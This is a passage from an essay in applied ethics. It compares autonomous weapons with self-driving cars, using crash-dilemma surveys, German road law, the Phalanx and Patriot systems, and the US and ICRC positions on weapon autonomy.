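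Jeb also seems entitled to compensation, which Endörfer thinks the *ex ante* approach cannot explain. Paying everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance has the same expected value for each of them as promising $500,000 to anyone who is hit, so before the accident, a person who cared only about expected value would have no reason to prefer the promise. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the 50 cents had already compensated him. By the same reasoning, Marta's family should receive compensation even though the cars were in her interest. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that everyone who uses self-driving cars should share such costs through a tax or compulsory insurance.

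A pedestrian may also object that a rule is unfair to her, whatever her overall risk. Suppose six people step into the road without looking, and a car avoids them by hitting a pedestrian on the pavement. In *Ethical Non-comparability* (2022), Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call it unfair to make an innocent person suffer for other people's carelessness. The German commission similarly said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A rule that minimised injuries might lower this pedestrian's yearly risk and still treat her unfairly, so the view needs a separate principle to protect her.

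### The patient ranked last

A patient on a transplant list agreed to join it, but the alternative may be death, and other people chose the formula. Her consent therefore does little to justify her place on the list. She is better off than she would be with no transplant service, but that would be true under almost any formula, including a very unfair one. She wants to know why the service uses a ranking that puts her last.

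The expected-risk argument is an answer to her if nobody could have predicted her position. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of patients survive under one formula and 70% under another, and that everyone is equally likely to fall ill and equally likely to end up in any position. Before anyone falls ill, the second formula gives everybody a better chance of survival. But suppose one woman has had a genetic condition since birth that would always put her last under the second formula. She was never going to benefit from its higher survival rate, so she is in the same situation as the 1,000 children for whom the third vaccine was certain to fail.

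If we ask what she would have chosen without knowing about her condition, the argument no longer concerns her actual prospects. That argument would also justify the cars that endanger cyclists, since people who did not know whether they cycled would choose the lower total. It is better to admit that a ranking needs further defence when some people can see in advance that they will lose. That defence may have to weigh saving more lives against helping those in most danger. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that *ex ante* contractualism captures our intuitions in many conflicts between these aims, but argues that it may be impossible to make it fit all of them.

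### The volunteer soldier

If consent were what mattered, autonomous weapons would be easier to justify against volunteers than against conscripts. Hardly anyone makes that distinction, and a commander usually could not tell which enemy soldiers had volunteered.

Defenders of the view can reply that accepting a risk differs from permitting someone to impose it. A cashier who works nights knows that a robber may shoot her, but he would still wrong her by doing so. Boxers, by contrast, permit each other's punches. If volunteer soldiers are like the cashier, their acceptance of risk does not justify using autonomous weapons against them. If they are like boxers and have accepted whatever the rules of war allow, they may have accepted autonomous weapons too. Defenders would then have to argue that consent is not enough unless the soldier also benefits.

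A weapon may not have to benefit the person it is used against, however. A man who attacks a stranger with a knife gains nothing from the stranger's self-defence, but that does not make the self-defence wrong. If an enemy soldier is liable to be killed, his lack of benefit may not matter either. If he is not liable, his lack of benefit counts as much against shooting him with a rifle as against sending a machine to kill him. Like the appeal to intention, this view separates weapons from cars better than it separates autonomous weapons from ordinary ones.

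### When both sides have the weapons

Statman (2014) suggests in *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War* that war could become more ethical if remote-controlled machines increasingly fought each other in place of people. Autonomous weapons might have the same effect. The table gives invented figures for a soldier's chance of dying in a war between two countries, A and B.

| Who has autonomous weapons? | Risk to A's soldiers | Risk to B's soldiers |
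|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 5% | 5% |
| Only A | 1% | 8% |
| Only B | 8% | 1% |
| Both countries | 2% | 2% |

Every soldier is safer if both countries have the weapons than if neither does. But each country's adoption puts the other's soldiers at greater risk. If country A adopts them first, the risk to country B's soldiers rises from 5% to 8%. If B follows, the risk to A's soldiers rises from 1% to 2%. The expected-risk argument therefore counts against each decision taken separately but in favor of the two taken together.

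Defenders of cars should probably judge the decisions together, because they judge traffic that way. One more car on the road endangers other people, and the justification is that those people also gain from the general practice of driving. If the people whom autonomous weapons endanger also gain from their general use, those who hold this view can object only to one-sided use, not to the weapons as such. A treaty that let both countries have them might even be better for soldiers than a ban. This assumes that the weapons do not lead to more wars or put civilians in greater danger. Statman also asks whether there is sound evidence that drones threaten civilians more than other weapons do.

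### How to tell this view from the intention view

The two views conflict in some cases, such as the war in the table. The machines' users still intend to kill enemy soldiers, so someone who objects to intentional killing without a human judgement about each victim will object to both countries' weapons. Someone concerned only with expected risk will welcome them.

For the cars that are bad at detecting bicycles, the two views' verdicts are reversed. The makers do not want any cyclist to die, and the cars save 600 lives a year overall, so the doctrine of double effect would probably allow them if the makers had taken due care. Under the expected-risk argument, cyclists can object because the cars make other people safer while putting cyclists at greater risk.

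In 1975 the philosopher John Harris described a lottery that tests the expected-risk argument more severely. Whenever several patients need organs, the state kills a healthy person chosen at random and uses that person's organs to save them. If everyone is equally likely to need an organ, this lowers everyone's chance of death, just as the cars in Marta's country do. The lottery horrifies most people, even if they assume nobody could rig it. The obvious explanation is that it kills people as a means to save others, whereas Marta's death did not help anyone.

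So a person who accepts the cars but rejects the lottery can't rely on expected risk alone. She could add that no scheme may deliberately kill people who are not liable to be killed, however much safer it makes everyone. Whether this principle also rules out the war between machines depends on whether the soldiers on each side are liable.

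## Self-driving cars and crash trade-offs

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argues that self-driving cars are closer to weapons than they seem. For crash trade-offs, the software has to be designed to favor hitting one thing over another, which Lin thinks is very like choosing a target. If so, the cars may violate the principle that people who are not liable to be killed must not be killed deliberately, even though nobody builds them to kill people.

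### Lin's comparison with targeting

A self-driving car cannot always deal with danger safely by braking or handing control back to its passenger. Braking hard can be dangerous on a wet road or with a lorry close behind. Handing back control is often too slow, since distracted drivers in some simulator experiments needed up to 40 seconds to understand what was happening around them, and a typical accident allows only a second or two. Some crashes will happen whatever the car does, because people and animals run into the road. Lin concludes that engineers must optimise crashes as well as avoid them, by programming the car to take whichever course is likely to do the least harm.

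Suppose a self-driving car must hit one of two vehicles. If the engineers want to protect its passengers, it should hit the lighter one, such as a motorcycle. If they want to protect everyone else, it should hit the heavier one, or one with a good safety record, such as a Volvo. Either way, they have decided in advance what kind of vehicle the car will hit. Lin says that this "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". In a 2014 passage quoted in Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian*, he had already compared it with military weapons and warned that such targeting would lead the industry down "legally and morally dangerous paths".

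His best example has two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm will hit him. He is then worse off for having been careful, and other riders may stop wearing helmets. Engineers could instead program the car to hit the rider without a helmet because he was reckless, but then they would be deciding who deserves to be hurt.

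The comparison is right that the weapon and the car both sort people by description and treat them differently on that basis. But a weapon uses its description of a soldier to find someone to hit, and it keeps searching if it finds nobody. The car uses its description of a helmet only to decide which collision would be less bad, and on a clear road it hits nobody. The car's makers would be delighted if the rider were unhurt, while a commander would think the weapon had failed if it left every enemy soldier unhurt.

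Another reply is that the car selects no one and only distributes risk. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) gives the example of a car travelling between a cyclist and a lorry, where any sideways move makes someone safer and someone else less safe. Nobody would say that the car targets the cyclist by keeping away from the lorry. This reply is weaker when the car is certain to hit one of two motorcyclists, because distributing the risk then means choosing between them. The reply that the car does not aim at anyone's death still works in that case.

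However, Lin objects that Volvo drivers bear the burden through no fault of their own. This is an objection about fairness, and it does not depend on anyone intending a death. Cyclists whom a car's sensors often miss have a similar objection, and the expected-risk argument already takes such objections seriously. People who object mainly to intentional killing can therefore accept much of what Lin says and still distinguish cars from weapons. Doing both is harder for people who think no machine should choose between lives without understanding what is at stake, because they object to the choice itself.

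### One crash in three versions

A driverless taxi comes round a bend at 50 km/h. Five people are in the road, too close for it to stop, and a man is waiting at a bus stop on the pavement. The taxi could do one of three things.

- **Braking:** it brakes in its lane and hits the five people at a lower speed.
- **Swerving:** it steers onto the pavement, where the man is standing, because that is the only way round the five.
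- **Ramming:** its brakes have failed and it cannot get round the five, so it steers into the man because the collision will slow it down before it reaches them.

Suppose the man sees the taxi coming and jumps clear. If the taxi is braking, his escape makes no difference to anyone. If it is swerving, his escape means that all six people survive. If it is ramming, his escape ruins the plan, because the taxi reaches the five at full speed. Only ramming uses the man as a means, and the doctrine of double effect rules it out for that reason.

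Swerving may still be unfair to the man, who had nothing to do with the danger. But even someone who condemns the swerve can see that it differs from an attack.

Ramming is much more like an attack, even though its purpose doesn't require the man's death. A commander who only wants to capture a hill doesn't need the enemy soldiers to die either. In one respect ramming is worse than most uses of an autonomous weapon, because the man has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed.

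Hitting the man would also barely slow the taxi. If the taxi weighs 1,500 kg and the man 75 kg, and they move together after the impact, the taxi's speed falls from 50 km/h to 50 × 1,500 ÷ 1,575, or about 47.6 km/h. The taxi would probably kill him and slow by less than 3 km/h. Hitting a stationary car of its own weight would halve its speed, so a realistic case of ramming would involve an occupied car. The people inside might well survive, which makes the choice less terrible but more tempting.

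### Could software tell the versions apart?

Lin expects programmers to use cost functions, which score each option by how bad its outcome is expected to be, so that the car can take the option with the lowest score. In the simplest kind, the software estimates each person's chance of dying on a given path and adds the chances together. Lin imagines a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus partly in its lane. The bus carries 28 children and a driver, and the car carries one passenger, so a collision would endanger 30 people. If each has a one in three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 10. Driving off the cliff would certainly kill the passenger but nobody else, so the expected number is 1. The car therefore drives off the cliff, and it would do the same whenever the average risk of death in a collision was above 1 in 30.

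A function like this does not distinguish swerving from ramming, because it compares only the totals. If its predictions included how much a collision slows the car, the car would ram an occupied vehicle whenever that lowered the total, even if nobody at the company had ever thought of using people to slow it down.

Eggert doubted that programmers could write the difference between a means and a side effect into software, but a rough version seems possible. Before accepting a path, the software could recalculate the outcome without the person the car would hit. Without the man at the bus stop, swerving is just as good for the five, but ramming is worse for them. The software could reject any path whose benefit depends on hitting someone. This test would not capture everything philosophers mean by using someone, and it would be only as reliable as the car's predictions, but it would rule out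 the clearest cases.

A simpler option is to design the car only to avoid crashes. According to *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, such a car cannot choose when every path is likely to kill someone. It would still do something, such as brake or follow the path its software happened to score best. The company would then have a policy on whom to hit without having considered whether that policy was fair.

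### Passengers who approve of sacrifice but won't buy it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans what a car should do when it can save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. They ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in all. In one, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral to sacrifice the passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

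Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect them. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government did not regulate its crash programming, but 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths. The researchers worry that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the switch to safer cars.

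A person can consistently approve of a rule and decline to follow it alone. Someone may favour higher taxes, for example, without donating to the government. But that does not explain why participants were also reluctant to have the law require the sacrifice, since a law would bind everyone. They may have thought the sacrifice was admirable but not obligatory, like that of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. Asking which choice is "more moral" does not show whether participants saw the sacrifice as obligatory or only admirable.

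Participants thought the sacrifice was about equally moral whether a human driver or an algorithm made it, but they were more willing to see the law enforce it for algorithms. This apparent double standard is defensible, because a law can change what a programmer writes months beforehand but can do little about how a frightened driver reacts.

The purchase figures deserve less weight than the moral judgements, because participants were guessing whether they would buy a car that was not yet for sale. Bonnefon and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants, whom they recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for 25 cents each, do not necessarily represent Americans in general. In the scenarios, participants knew exactly who would die, which would be uncertain before a real crash.

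### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected far more judgements through a game-like website. In each session, visitors saw 13 crashes and chose which of two outcomes they preferred for each. The crashes differed in nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The site recorded 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

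Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They also tended to favour women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

A car programmed to follow these answers would come closer to the targeting Lin fears, in which the car identifies a kind of person and steers towards them. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, told Scientific American in *Survey Polls the World* that some of the answers were unethical, such as saving dogs over criminals. The visitors had chosen to play the game, so even millions of them may not represent their countries. The most serious criticism is that the visitors had no way to say that a victim's age or sex should not matter.

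In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about whom self-driving cars should save. One group had to choose between saving men and saving women, and 87.7% chose women. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did. Bigman and Gray point out that a game that forced people to choose between black and white victims might reveal racial bias, but it would not show that anyone wanted racist cars.

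The Moral Machine researchers replied that the wording had made equal treatment look better than it was. Only the other two options mentioned killing, although one could also describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The researchers added unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common answer for social status. For age, most answers still favoured the young.

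Treating people equally also doesn't determine which way a car should steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore offered 102 people specific rules that ignore personal characteristics: staying on course, choosing at random, and alternating between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

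The table shows how often people chose the impartial option in these studies.

| Impartial option offered | Ignoring sex | Ignoring age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

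Support for ignoring sex barely depends on the wording, but support for ignoring age falls from about three quarters to well under half as the options become more explicit about what the car will do. The studies used different samples, and the last sample was small, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the preference for saving children can't be dismissed as a product of the Moral Machine's design.

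Paulo and colleagues also describe experiments by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, in which people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that chose at random. This held even when the group killed was not the one the participants would have saved. People seem to object especially to a car that picks its victims by the group they belong to, even though nobody wants the victims dead.

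### The German rules

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission issued rules for self-driving cars that prohibit any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age, and give human life priority over animals. The commission also held that engineers cannot standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. It could not agree on whether a car should put its passengers or other road users first.

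Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. The amended Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics.

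The Act therefore rules out a car that spares the executive and hits the homeless man. It does not specify whether five lives count for more than one, and the law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the Act does not expressly prohibit such counting. The Act also does not distinguish swerving from ramming, though the constitution's protection of human dignity would be a strong ground for objecting to a car that used someone's body to stop itself. In the motorcyclist case, a duty to reduce harm favours hitting the rider with the helmet, unless wearing a helmet counts as a personal characteristic.

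In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) thinks these gaps prevent the Act from being a model for other countries. Kirchmair argues that legislators should settle such questions instead of leaving them to companies or individuals, and that European states' duty to protect life supports minimising harm, perhaps even when this means setting some lives against others. The first point is persuasive because, if the law leaves open whether to count lives, each company has to decide for itself, and people on the pavement have no say.

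### Driverless cars in service

Companies seldom explain how their cars would choose between saving passengers and saving other people. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff found the industry very reluctant to discuss this choice, because any answer could alienate customers or the public.

German law is more specific about what a car should do before a crash becomes unavoidable. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. It can then suggest a manoeuvre that would let it continue, which a human supervisor may approve. But if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the car must stop instead of carrying it out. These rules make crash trade-offs less likely but don't set out how to resolve them.

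The safety record of driverless taxis is easier to examine. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, reported in 2025 on 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in those cities. Waymo's own researchers produced these figures, which cover cities the company chose. This is too few miles to show much about deaths, because American traffic kills only about one person in every 80 million miles.

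On these figures, pedestrians and cyclists both benefited, as they must for the expected-risk argument to hold. That answers one objection to the cars, but not Lin's, because crash totals do not show whether the software ever chose one person over another.

### Are real dilemmas too rare to matter?

Engineers often complain that cases like the taxi and the bus stop hardly ever happen. Lin replies that thought experiments do not have to be realistic. Scientists have sent spiders into space to learn how gravity affects their webs, and it does not matter that spiders do not live there. Awad and colleagues add that nobody knows how often drivers face such dilemmas, because some die in the crash and others never realise they had a choice. They think we need to agree on a rule however rare the cases are.

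Even very rare events add up across a country. Suppose a true dilemma occurs once every billion miles. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so if all their cars drove themselves, there would be about 3,000 such dilemmas a year.

But rarity does matter when engineers choose the rule. Suppose they program cars to swerve towards one person whenever the software detects five in the road whom it cannot otherwise avoid. In a true dilemma, this saves a net four lives. Suppose a true dilemma occurs once in a billion miles, but the software wrongly detects one every 100 million miles, perhaps because it mistakes reflections for pedestrians, and each mistaken swerve kills someone. Over a billion miles, the rule saves four lives but kills ten people in false alarms. Cars that always braked in their lane would do better overall, despite doing worse in the true dilemma. The result would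 be reversed if there were fewer than four false alarms for every true dilemma, so the case for always braking depends on how good the software is.

This is a contingent reason for staying on course, which was already the most popular impartial option. It does not apply to the ordinary choices that shift small risks between road users. A fleet that always kept slightly too far from lorries and too close to cyclists could cause more deaths that way in a year than in all its dilemmas.

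## Automated missile defences

Anyone who objects to weapons that choose their own targets has to account for the Phalanx, a gun that navies have used on warships since 1980. In automatic mode, it finds an object, classifies it as a threat and shoots it without human approval, yet hardly anybody protests. The Phalanx is a harder case for these critics than self-driving cars, which they can dismiss because cars are not weapons.

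One response is to define autonomous weapons in a way that excludes the Phalanx. Dombrovszki does not count it as autonomous, because an operator can stop it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow calls it automatic and reserves "autonomous" for weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, people remain unsure what they will attack and why. But both definitions would also exclude a border gun that shoots anything warm that moves in a 50-metre strip while a guard sits beside a stop switch, because the gun is simple and supervised. Most critics of autonomous weapons would be horrified by such a gun, so they must have some other reason for tolerating the Phalanx.

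### How a Phalanx decides to fire

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with its own radars and computer. In automatic mode it works roughly as follows.

1. A search radar sweeps the sea and sky around the ship and detects a moving object.
2. The computer works out the object's distance, speed and direction.
3. It compares these with criteria that people set beforehand. The object must be coming closer, at a speed within a certain range, and must still be able to hit the ship.
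4. If the object meets the criteria, a second radar follows it and the computer aims the gun ahead of it.
5. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks the bullets as well as the object, and the computer keeps correcting the aim to close the gap between them.
6. The gun stops when the object breaks up or no longer threatens the ship, and the search begins again.

This sequence does not establish that the object is a missile, because the criteria describe how an object moves, and an aircraft can move the same way. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack plane that was towing a practice target. An officer had ordered the gun to fire while the plane was still within its range. Both crew members ejected and survived.

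A missile flying just above the waves comes over the horizon about 25 km from the ship. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 700 metres a second it arrives in 36. In theory a person has time to approve one shot, but radar may pick up a small missile late, and the gun is effective only over about the last 1.5 km, which the slower missile covers in five seconds and the faster one in two. Attackers also fire several missiles together. A sailor who needs three seconds to approve each shot cannot keep up with six missiles that arrive within ten seconds. The captain could approve the whole group in advance, but that is more or less the same as switching to automatic mode.

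### Changing one feature at a time

Five features might explain why people accept these defences. They shoot at objects, they defend rather than attack, they cover a small area, a person supervises them, and there is no time to ask anyone before firing. Because the real systems usually have all five, people's acceptance of them does not show which features matter. To find out, we can imagine a ship's gun that shoots down unmanned missiles and never makes a mistake, then remove each feature in turn while keeping the rest.

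Suppose an unmanned drone approaches at 50 metres a second from 30 km away. The crew has ten minutes to act, but leaves the gun in automatic mode and does something else. If the gun never errs, the crew wrongs nobody. If the drone were instead a piloted aircraft, many people would want somebody to use those ten minutes to radio the pilot. So lack of time seems to excuse the crew from a judgement they would otherwise have a duty to make, and they have that duty only when somebody may die.

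If having no time to consult a human were enough to justify letting a machine decide to fire, it would justify autonomous attack aircraft as well as ships' guns. Sparrow writes that winning in modern air combat may depend on decisions made within seconds, and that one day only autonomous weapons may react fast enough to survive. Countries that kept building faster weapons would also be creating their own excuse for leaving the decision to machines.

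Removing the supervisor makes little difference either. When a missile is within reach for only two seconds, the supervisor can do little about that shot and mostly serves to prevent the next one. Supervisors are useful because they catch errors, and this gun makes none. Real supervisors also make errors. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

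If an automated defence system shoots down only unmanned missiles, expanding the defended area from a few kilometres around a ship to a whole continent simply protects more people. The size of the area matters when people may be among the targets, because whoever switches the system on knows less about who will enter a larger area.

Whether a weapon defends or attacks matters less than it seems to. A drone that searched for unmanned missile launchers and destroyed them on the ground would be attacking, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with letting it choose which launcher to hit. Conversely, a Phalanx on an invader's ship is defending the ship when it shoots down missiles that the invaded country has fired in self-defence. If we object to that, we are objecting to the invasion. Defensive weapons do have one practical advantage, because an object racing towards a ship can be recognised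 as dangerous by its movement. An attacking weapon usually has to rely on what its target looks like, which makes mistakes more likely.

With an unmanned target, then, the gun can lose any one of the other four features and remain acceptable in principle.

### From a missile to a soldier

Suppose a bomber with two people aboard is diving at a ship with a crew of 200. The gun is still defending a small area under human supervision, but there is no time to ask the supervisor for permission to fire. Most people would probably let it fire, though with more regret than if the bomber were empty.

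In the next case, the gun stands at the edge of a military base, and an enemy soldier runs towards it with a rifle. Many people who accepted the previous case will object to this one. But this case changes the time available as well as the target. If the soldier has to run 200 metres at five metres a second, a guard has 40 seconds to watch him, shout a warning and see whether he drops the rifle. To change only the target, we have to suppose that the soldier is carrying a bomb and is two seconds from the fence when the sensors first detect him. It is then hard to explain why he has a stronger complaint than the two people in the bomber. Much of the objection to shooting soldiers automatically seems to arise because there is usually time to give them a chance to surrender.

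The table shows what each of the four positions implies for each target if the gun makes no more mistakes than a human crew. The ordinary runner is in the last column.

| Position | Unmanned missile | Crewed bomber | Advancing soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cars stand or fall together | Those who accept the cars accept the gun | No change | No change |
| No machine should decide who lives or dies | No objection, unless the system must choose whom to protect | Objection begins, but saving 200 sailors may outweigh it | Objection is much harder to outweigh, because a guard has time to decide |
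| Intentional killing requires a human judgement | No objection | Objection begins, if the deaths count as intended | Objection applies fully |
| Consent, benefit and shared risk matter | No objection | Objection begins, because the attackers gain nothing | Same objection, no stronger |

Even automated missile defences, which shoot at objects rather than people, can end up deciding between lives. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, estimates where each one will land and normally ignores those heading for open ground. If two rockets were heading for different villages and only one interceptor remained, a system in automatic mode would choose which village to save. That choice would resemble allocating ventilators during a shortage, so people who object to machines making allocation decisions would have to object to it too.

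For people who object to intentional killing, the difficult case is the bomber in the second column, which raises the same problem as an occupied tank. If the crew's deaths are only a side effect, the objectors' verdict changes at the soldier. If the deaths count as intended, it changes one step earlier, and anyone who accepts the gun has to say that saving the ship outweighs the objection.

The appeal to benefit also starts to count against the gun when it fires at a bomber, but only weakly, because the attackers have no complaint if they are liable to be killed.

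### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq weakened the claim that missile defences target only objects. In both, the Patriot, an American ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft as well as missiles, killed allied aircrew because its computer had classified their aircraft as missiles.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. According to the British Ministry of Defence inquiry's 2004 report, a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they had to cover many such missiles made around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery sent a radio signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but received no reply. The inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably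 lost power.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of what was flying nearby. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

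On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* that the crew readied the launchers in case they needed to fire, but had left the system in automatic mode, so it launched by itself.

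In both cases the system classified the aircraft as a missile and aimed at it as one. A rule that a weapon may aim only at objects limits what people program it to look for, but it cannot guarantee that nobody is inside what the weapon finds. This matters a good deal under the doctrine of double effect, because nobody intended the three airmen's deaths, and the army's responsibility therefore depends on whether it took due care. The system's criteria were designed for every anti-radiation missile in the world, although the British inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. This suggests that the army did not take enough care.

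The Tornado case also counts against relying on human approval, which adds very little when the person can only repeat the machine's judgement. People made the final decision to fire, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the computer that had misclassified it.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. Patriots mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 flights. Because allied flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even this low rate meant that two of the eleven targets were friendly. The task force found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suits a heavy missile attack, had been a poor match for a sky full of allied aircraft. It recommended giving operators more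 oversight and control.

The expected-risk argument may not apply to the aircrews. Troops on the ground gained most of the protection, while aircrews faced a new danger whenever they flew near a battery. But aircrews also lived on bases that the Patriots defended, so they may still have been safer overall. If they were not, they had the same complaint as the cyclists whom a car's sensors often miss.

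### Where the rules draw the line

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced one from 2012, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials and foreign leaders often cite a nonexistent American requirement for a human in the loop.

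Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces may field them. The directive exempts supervised systems that select "materiel targets" for local defence, to intercept attacks that are urgent or could overwhelm the defenders. This exemption contains all five features tested above. A weapon that lacks one of them, such as a gun that automatically shoots soldiers approaching a base, may still be approved, but it has to go through the senior review.

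The 2012 version expressly barred the defensive systems it allowed from selecting humans as targets, whereas the new one exempts only systems that target equipment. It also extends the exemption to systems that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels. One analyst told Breaking Defense that this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog, provided it defends itself against equipment and not people. The reasons that support the Phalanx do not easily justify this change, because losing an empty vehicle is much less serious than losing a ship with its crew.

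These rules may change again. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the department's definitions do need an update because nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in November meant to reform the slow approval process for counter-drone weapons. Faster approval is easier to defend for these weapons than for most, because drones carry no people, but a system that mistakes a light aircraft for a drone would repeat the Patriot's error.

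The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter position. In May 2021 it asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, to ban those that target human beings, and to restrict the rest. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a lightly edited version of an October 2025 paper, keeps these recommendations. The paper counts guns like the Phalanx as autonomous weapons and notes that armed forces mostly use such systems against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and under supervision. The ICRC wants to make something like this practice compulsory.

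Unlike the American exemption, its proposal does not require the weapon to be defensive. An autonomous weapon could search for targets as long as they were military "by nature", a category in which the ICRC includes tanks, fighter jets and warships. These usually have people inside. The proposal could therefore allow a weapon to sink a ship with 200 sailors on board, even though it would forbid the weapon to select a single soldier on foot.

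The ICRC's reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. A commander who switches on a weapon cannot know which of these it will encounter, whereas a tank will still be a tank an hour later. The difference is real but smaller than it seems, because a tank's crew can also be wounded or want to surrender, and Sparrow mentions old tanks in playgrounds for children to climb on.

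This argument is also mostly contingent, since much of it would not apply to a machine that recognised surrender as well as people do. The 2021 position appealed to ethics as well as law, but the 2026 paper deliberately leaves the ethical objections aside. People who object in principle to machines killing people can support the ICRC's ban, but they need their own explanation of why it should not also cover attacks on tanks with people inside.

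No treaty contains either line. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban at their November 2026 review conference in Geneva. Talks will continue until 2028. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations, while the Singaporean broadcaster CNA described opposition from both Russia and the United States. Existing humanitarian law still applies to these weapons, but each country decides for itself whether to treat people differently from objects.

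### A landmine that recognises soldiers

Like the Phalanx, landmines stay in one place and often defend it. In 1997 most countries nevertheless agreed to ban mines that a person sets off, mainly because such mines explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a mine that explodes only under enemy fighters, and they accept that it would be a moral improvement in this respect.

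Suppose a field of ordinary mines would kill ten soldiers and 40 civilians, while the new mines would kill the same ten soldiers and one civilian. Replacing the old mines would save 39 people and make nobody worse off. The three philosophers' objection still counts against the replacement, because on their view only the new mine chooses whom to kill. It seems odd to give the objection any weight here, since the ten soldiers die either way and have little reason to object to the mine checking who they are first.

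A better view is that the ordinary mine has the same fault. The ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they detect a person's presence and explode without further human action. Neither mine understands what it is doing, and a more selective fuse does not make that worse. The objection still applies when we compare the new mine with a sentry, who could call out to an approaching soldier and accept his surrender. The new mine can therefore be better than the ordinary mine it replaces and still be worse than a sentry.

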